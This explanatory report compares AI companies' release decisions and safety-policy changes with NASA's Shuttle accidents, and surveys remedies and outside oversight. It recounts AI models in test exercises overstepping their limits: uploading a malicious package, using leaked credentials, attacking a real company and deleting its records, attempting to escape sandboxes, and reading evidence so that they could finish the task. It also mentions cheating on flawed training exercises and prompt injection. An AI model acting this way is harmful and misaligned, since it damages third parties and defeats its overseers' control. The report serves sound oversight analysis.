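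All four happened in exercises in which a model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

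In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to finish the task.

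Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults. Its system cards described Mythos Preview searching for users' passwords and Fable 5 rationalizing price-fixing in a simulated business. The company wrote that the break-ins did "not represent categorically new failure modes," though they were more severe than anything it had reported before. Anthropic had released the models knowing of these faults, but its pre-release tests had not shown that the problem was this serious.

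It then built tests that reproduced parts of the incidents. One gave models an exercise they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Another gave them ordinary programming tasks they could not complete without trying to leave their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
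| Opus 4.6 | 21 percent | 56 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 percent | 48 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | 35 percent |
| Mythos 5 | 82 percent | 59 percent |
| Opus 5 | 31 percent | 15 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | 0 percent |

Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8, although the two had seemed similar in June. The earlier assessment had evidently not measured this behavior well. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic described this as an improvement but called their rates concerning. On the first test, however, the two models did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

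These rates are uncertain and probably higher than in ordinary use, because an AI system simulated the outside world and actively tried to provoke bad behavior. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, but it sets no maximum rate for this kind of test. Without a limit set in advance, readers cannot tell what result would have kept a model from release.

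Anthropic paused its hacking exercises on unreleased models and resumed them after adding a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Partners that run such exercises must now check that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. They must also tell the model not to use the internet; earlier instructions had only claimed that it had no access.

The company also looked for causes in training. It had found that flawed exercises, which a model could pass only by cheating, contributed heavily to bad behavior. In April it had stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use longer. By then Anthropic was producing exercises faster than it could check them.

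### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the limits in 48 percent of cases without safeguards, while the new GPT-6 Astra never did.

Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in September. Selected customers received it before the general public, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

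### Why the rules and tests changed

The companies revised many of their thresholds and tests in 2025 and 2026. Some changes made the rules looser and others made them stricter.

| Date | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below | Better measure: abilities did not come in neat levels |
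| April 2025 | OpenAI raised the highest risk it would release from "medium" to "high," with safeguards, and allowed for "critical" in some cases | Reliance on safeguards, and a rival's conduct |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring one level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders | A new analysis of the threat |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to keep risk acceptable | Rivals' expected conduct |
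| April 2026 | Anthropic relied more on trends and staff opinion to judge Mythos Preview | The model had outgrown many scored tests |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research | Better measure |
| May 2026 | Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons | Better measure |
| By September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI added tests based on the break-ins | Evidence of harm |

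The reasons in the table do not include a lack of harm from earlier releases. That reassurance may still have influenced the decision-makers, but a changelog would not show it.

Anthropic made the largest change and gave its rivals' conduct as the reason. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had included a promise to pause if necessary. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful companies continued. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic weakened the promise because of a forecast, acknowledging that the situation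 it feared had "not yet arisen."

OpenAI's 2025 rule has a similar exception. According to Fortune (2025), the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic released Fable 5 three months before OpenAI released Astra, so OpenAI may have been able to use the exception, but it may instead have judged its own safeguards sufficient.

At the same time, OpenAI moved the risk of manipulation out of its framework and said it would address that risk through its terms of service. "Harmful manipulation" returned in May 2026 as one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. New legal requirements probably explain the return better than any new evidence about the risk.

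Automated research was hard to measure from the start. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold, but that ruling out a crossing required judgments "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with others. One, for sabotage by widely trusted AI systems, was stricter, since Anthropic believed it covered several earlier models. Another would be crossed if AI had doubled the pace of progress. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that it remained below the threshold.

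The change to the novel-weapons threshold is the closest parallel to NASA changing a limit after its hardware had failed to meet it. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" a skilled team create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. In April Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. The new version, published two weeks before Fable 5's release, applies only if a model can replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need.

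There is a reasonable case for this change. An earlier version of the policy had used a similar standard, and in Anthropic's trials neither the biologists nor the model produced a catastrophe plan free of critical flaws. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 broader biology safeguards than its earlier models had. But the company chose the new wording after it knew how its model compared with the old wording. Internal drafts from before the trials could show whether Anthropic had always meant the narrower standard.

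## Whether the Shuttle lessons apply to AI releases

Several writers have argued that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistakes, but they disagree about what the companies have come to treat as normal.

### What critics think is becoming normal

In *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay on OECD.AI, a former spacecraft test engineer who now develops standards for managing AI risk worries that developers build larger models first and evaluate the dangers afterward. These models often behave in ways nobody expected. The essay compares this behavior to the O-ring erosion because both are signs that people do not fully understand the system they are using.

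*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes a December 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models do not consistently follow instructions. He says companies drop human checks and let models take consequential actions because "it worked last time." One danger he has in mind is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. He argues that companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

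Past success is even weaker evidence that an AI system is safe from attackers than it was that the Shuttle was safe to fly. Cold weather reached Florida by chance, but someone who discovers a flaw in an AI system can wait to exploit it until the system controls something valuable.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 post signed "Moonshot Safety," argues that companies are normalizing inadequate testing. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used under time pressure to debug the software for evaluating that same model. According to the post, Anthropic disclosed the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own tests, but had no formal procedure for managing it.

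Anthropic had once promised to define its next danger level before training models at the level below, and the post also criticizes it for not doing so. Anthropic withdrew the promise in March 2025, two months before it first treated a model as reaching the lower level. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders could no longer hold it to the promise when it became relevant.

The post presents the Apollo program as the better example, because each mission had to meet set criteria before the next could fly. NASA also stopped crewed flights for 20 months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. But the program was less orderly than the post suggests. In 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before a planned test of the lunar module in Earth orbit, because the module was late.

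In *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people stop reacting to alarms that come too often. They also think most AI organizations rely on intuition and authority to decide whether a safety measure reduces overall risk. They use Challenger to show that accidents can happen without competitive pressure, but it is a poor example because NASA was trying to sell launches at competitive prices. AI companies also have direct rivals, so this mistake makes the Shuttle seem less comparable to AI releases than it is.

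Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They find four conditions in both NASA's history and today's AI companies: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy and weakening outside oversight. They concede that companies learning under difficult conditions could produce the same evidence.

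Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from normalizing danger by what prompts companies to revise their safety policies. Companies that are learning should respond to new information about safety, while those that are normalizing danger should respond to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI made eight main changes to their rules and tests in 2025 and 2026. The companies attributed two to rivals' conduct and two to evidence of harm or a new analysis of a threat. The other four concerned measurement that had improved or become harder, which fits either explanation. The result is inconclusive because it relies on the companies' own stated reasons, but it does not support the view that their safety policies have simply declined.

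### Important differences from the Shuttle

The Shuttle's engineers could recognize a burned O-ring as a fault because the design allowed no erosion. Language models have no comparable specification. Developers train a model and then test what it does, and every model makes some mistakes, so another mistake does not necessarily violate a standard. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behavior is often unclear in AI. Without an agreed standard, critics can apply the term "normalization of deviance" to any release they dislike.

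But AI companies have set some limits themselves. If a hacking exercise names the permitted targets, an attack on an unrelated company is as clear a violation as O-ring erosion was. The capability thresholds in the release frameworks are also limits, though vaguer ones. The Shuttle comparison is useful when people can check whether a limit has moved, but if nobody set a limit, it is better to criticize its absence.

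Staged release also differs from a Shuttle launch because companies use it partly to find small failures, by letting employees or selected customers try a model first. NASA could not expose only part of a crew to a faulty joint. AI developers also get far more data, since a popular model can handle more conversations in a day than the Shuttle could have flown missions in thousands of years.

These advantages apply mainly to failures that ordinary use can trigger. *Organizational Risks* gives the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. Its success in ordinary games had hidden a weakness, and researchers found an unusual strategy that let amateurs beat it consistently. Similarly, NASA's inspectors learned from recovered boosters how much rubber hot gas had eroded from the rings, but very little about whether a ring would seal at 31°F. A trial with trusted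 customers may reveal many faults in a model without showing what a criminal could do with it.

Developers can also fix many faults after release or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026. Nobody could recall Challenger after its boosters ignited. This difference is a good reason to accept some faults in a new model that would be unacceptable in a Shuttle.

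The advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because other people can keep and run their own copies. *Organizational Risks* points out that a leak or theft could have the same effect. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo earlier harm. Switching off Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the systems that had installed it. A fix can also create a new fault, as when NASA raised the leak-check pressure and blew holes in the putty.

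Many AI failures do only minor harm. A company can reasonably accept a low rate of wrong answers if users can notice and correct them, but NASA could not reasonably accept a low rate of leaking field joints. However, the O-ring damage NASA's reviewers saw also varied in severity, until one of Challenger's joints failed to seal. Mild failures are reassuring only if engineers have reason to think that worse ones would develop gradually enough to notice.

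Another difference, according to Barkett and colleagues, is that AI companies employ substantial safety teams and openly discuss the dangers of their products. This awareness should help, but NASA's second accident shows that it may not be enough. NASA lost Columbia even though the Rogers Commission had reported 16 years before the shuttle's final launch and Vaughan's book had been in print for about seven years.

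Because of these differences, the Shuttle comparison applies well only to a fairly narrow set of decisions. These are decisions where the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and where the case for release depends heavily on the absence of earlier disasters. A model that can break into critical computer systems fits this description much better than a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong.

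### Remedies and their record at NASA

Critics have proposed many remedies for AI releases, and NASA's history provides some evidence about six of them.

| Remedy | NASA failure it addresses | What happened when NASA tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Write limits before seeing results | Mulloy set aside the predicted maximum for erosion after 51-B exceeded it | Weather limits stopped launches, but managers changed limits on hardware |
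| Make exceptions expire | More than 1,100 waivers went unreviewed for ten years | Too little evidence to judge |
| Track anomalies across releases | Reviewers considered O-ring damage one flight at a time | The records before Columbia were incomplete |
| Require proof of safety | Thiokol's engineers had to argue that launching was unsafe | It worked for Starliner's return in 2024 |
| Carry dissent to the person who decides | Aldrich and Moore did not hear Thiokol's objections | It worked in 2006, but the launch went ahead |
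| Give reviewers their own funds and tests | Safety staff depended on the programs they checked | NASA never fully adopted it |

**Limits written in advance** worked best at NASA when they were easy to measure and obeying them caused little disruption. NASA postponed Challenger's launch on 27 January because of high crosswinds, without a long debate. But when the boosters' attachment rings failed a strength test before Columbia's last flight, a manager lowered the strength requirement to keep the launch on schedule.

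An AI capability threshold resembles the strength requirement more than the wind limit, because it is hard to measure and reaching it may mean months of work for a company. Someone who is not responsible for the release should therefore have to approve any change to the threshold. The company could also report each model's result under both the old and new wording, so readers can see whether the change affected the decision.

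**Exceptions that expire.** Mulloy's waivers for the nozzle joint each covered one flight, but he kept renewing them. An expiry date therefore achieves little unless renewal requires something new, such as a completed repair or a better test. In 2006 NASA also limited some foam decisions to two flights, but the safe flights that followed don't show that the limit helped. For AI, an exception could expire with each new model, since a fault that was tolerable in one model may be dangerous in a more capable one.

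NASA's foam records included only what managers had labeled an anomaly. Anthropic avoided this weakness when it searched its test runs for break-ins, because the search did not depend on earlier reports of a problem.

Unlike NASA, AI developers can also run an old model through a new test. Anthropic did this after the break-ins and found a gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 that its earlier tests had missed. Companies could do this routinely if they keep old models and complete records of their tests.

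Barkett and colleagues object to staged releases in which a model advances unless someone produces evidence of failure. They want developers to produce evidence of safety first, and they want the power to halt a release to be independent of the power to approve it.

NASA's rules already required contractors to show that a launch was safe in 1986, but that did not keep Thiokol's engineers from being overruled when they argued against launching Challenger the night before. NASA did better when it brought Starliner home without its crew, though that decision was easier because the astronauts could return in another company's capsule.

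AI companies often have a similar alternative in the previous model, as Anthropic did when it used Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5. But nobody can prove that a model will never cause serious harm, so a company also has to say, before it sees the results, how much evidence is enough. Otherwise, managers can decide that whatever evidence they have is enough.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and send them to senior leaders through people who are not under pressure to ship. NASA did this before STS-121, but Michael Griffin launched anyway. The process ensures that the person in charge knows about the objections, but it doesn't prevent a bad decision. It also depends on people submitting their objections, and Rodney Rocha did not send his angriest e-mail about requesting pictures of Columbia.

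The Columbia investigation provides some of the best evidence for having a reviewer with its own funds and tests. Within about five months of the accident, investigators had run a foam test on real wing panels that NASA had not run in more than 20 years of flights. But the accident had shown them where to look.

*Reflections on safety* cites the longer record of the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which checks that submarine hulls will hold. The Navy created it in 1963 after losing Thresher, and no certified submarine has sunk since. Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified, partly because of schedule pressure, according to the essay. The Navy never established why Scorpion sank, so its loss is weak evidence for the program. SUBSAFE also deals with a well-understood danger, while nobody can predict as reliably how an AI model will use its abilities.

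An outside reviewer of AI would also need enough time. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* proposes giving outside evaluators at least 60 working days, compared with the 20 recommended in the EU's code of practice. It also proposes barring companies from using models as capable as the one under test to help with the evaluation, unless a separate team checks the affected parts. Without time to run their own tests, reviewers would mostly argue about the developer's results, as NASA's safety staff had to do.

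Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them. Barkett and colleagues note that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so much of the expertise stays inside the companies. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

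### Who outside a company can check or stop a release

The newest outside check in the United States is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have an independent auditor assess whether its safety controls work. An independent board committee should receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

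In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date, it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

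The controls respond partly to the recent break-ins. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways."

These auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed, but the arrangement has some of the weaknesses of NASA's safety offices. The companies hire the auditors, and none of the dated commitments gives an auditor the power to delay a release. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors are also due to start a month before the companies must have minimum standards for them to check. They could help improve those standards, or they could only check whether each company followed the rules it wrote.

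The US government can also test some models before public release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an arrangement under which companies can submit advanced models up to 30 days before release. The government can also interrupt a release, as its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but that order was unexplained and very different from a regular safety review.

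The European Commission has had much stronger powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. Evaluators can get access to a model's weights and source code, and to anything else the company's own employees can use. The Commission can require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership and any contracts with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. In an urgent case, if it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious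 damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

This is much closer to a reviewer with its own tests than anything in the American accord. However, companies do not need the Commission's approval before each release, so the public may use a model before an outside evaluator has examined it.

The Commission's authority over earlier stages is in dispute because the AI Act exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the break-ins by the two companies' models could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the law covers such failures. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to act on dangerous behavior that appears only in tests, and Anthropic's four known break-ins happened during tests.

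The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.
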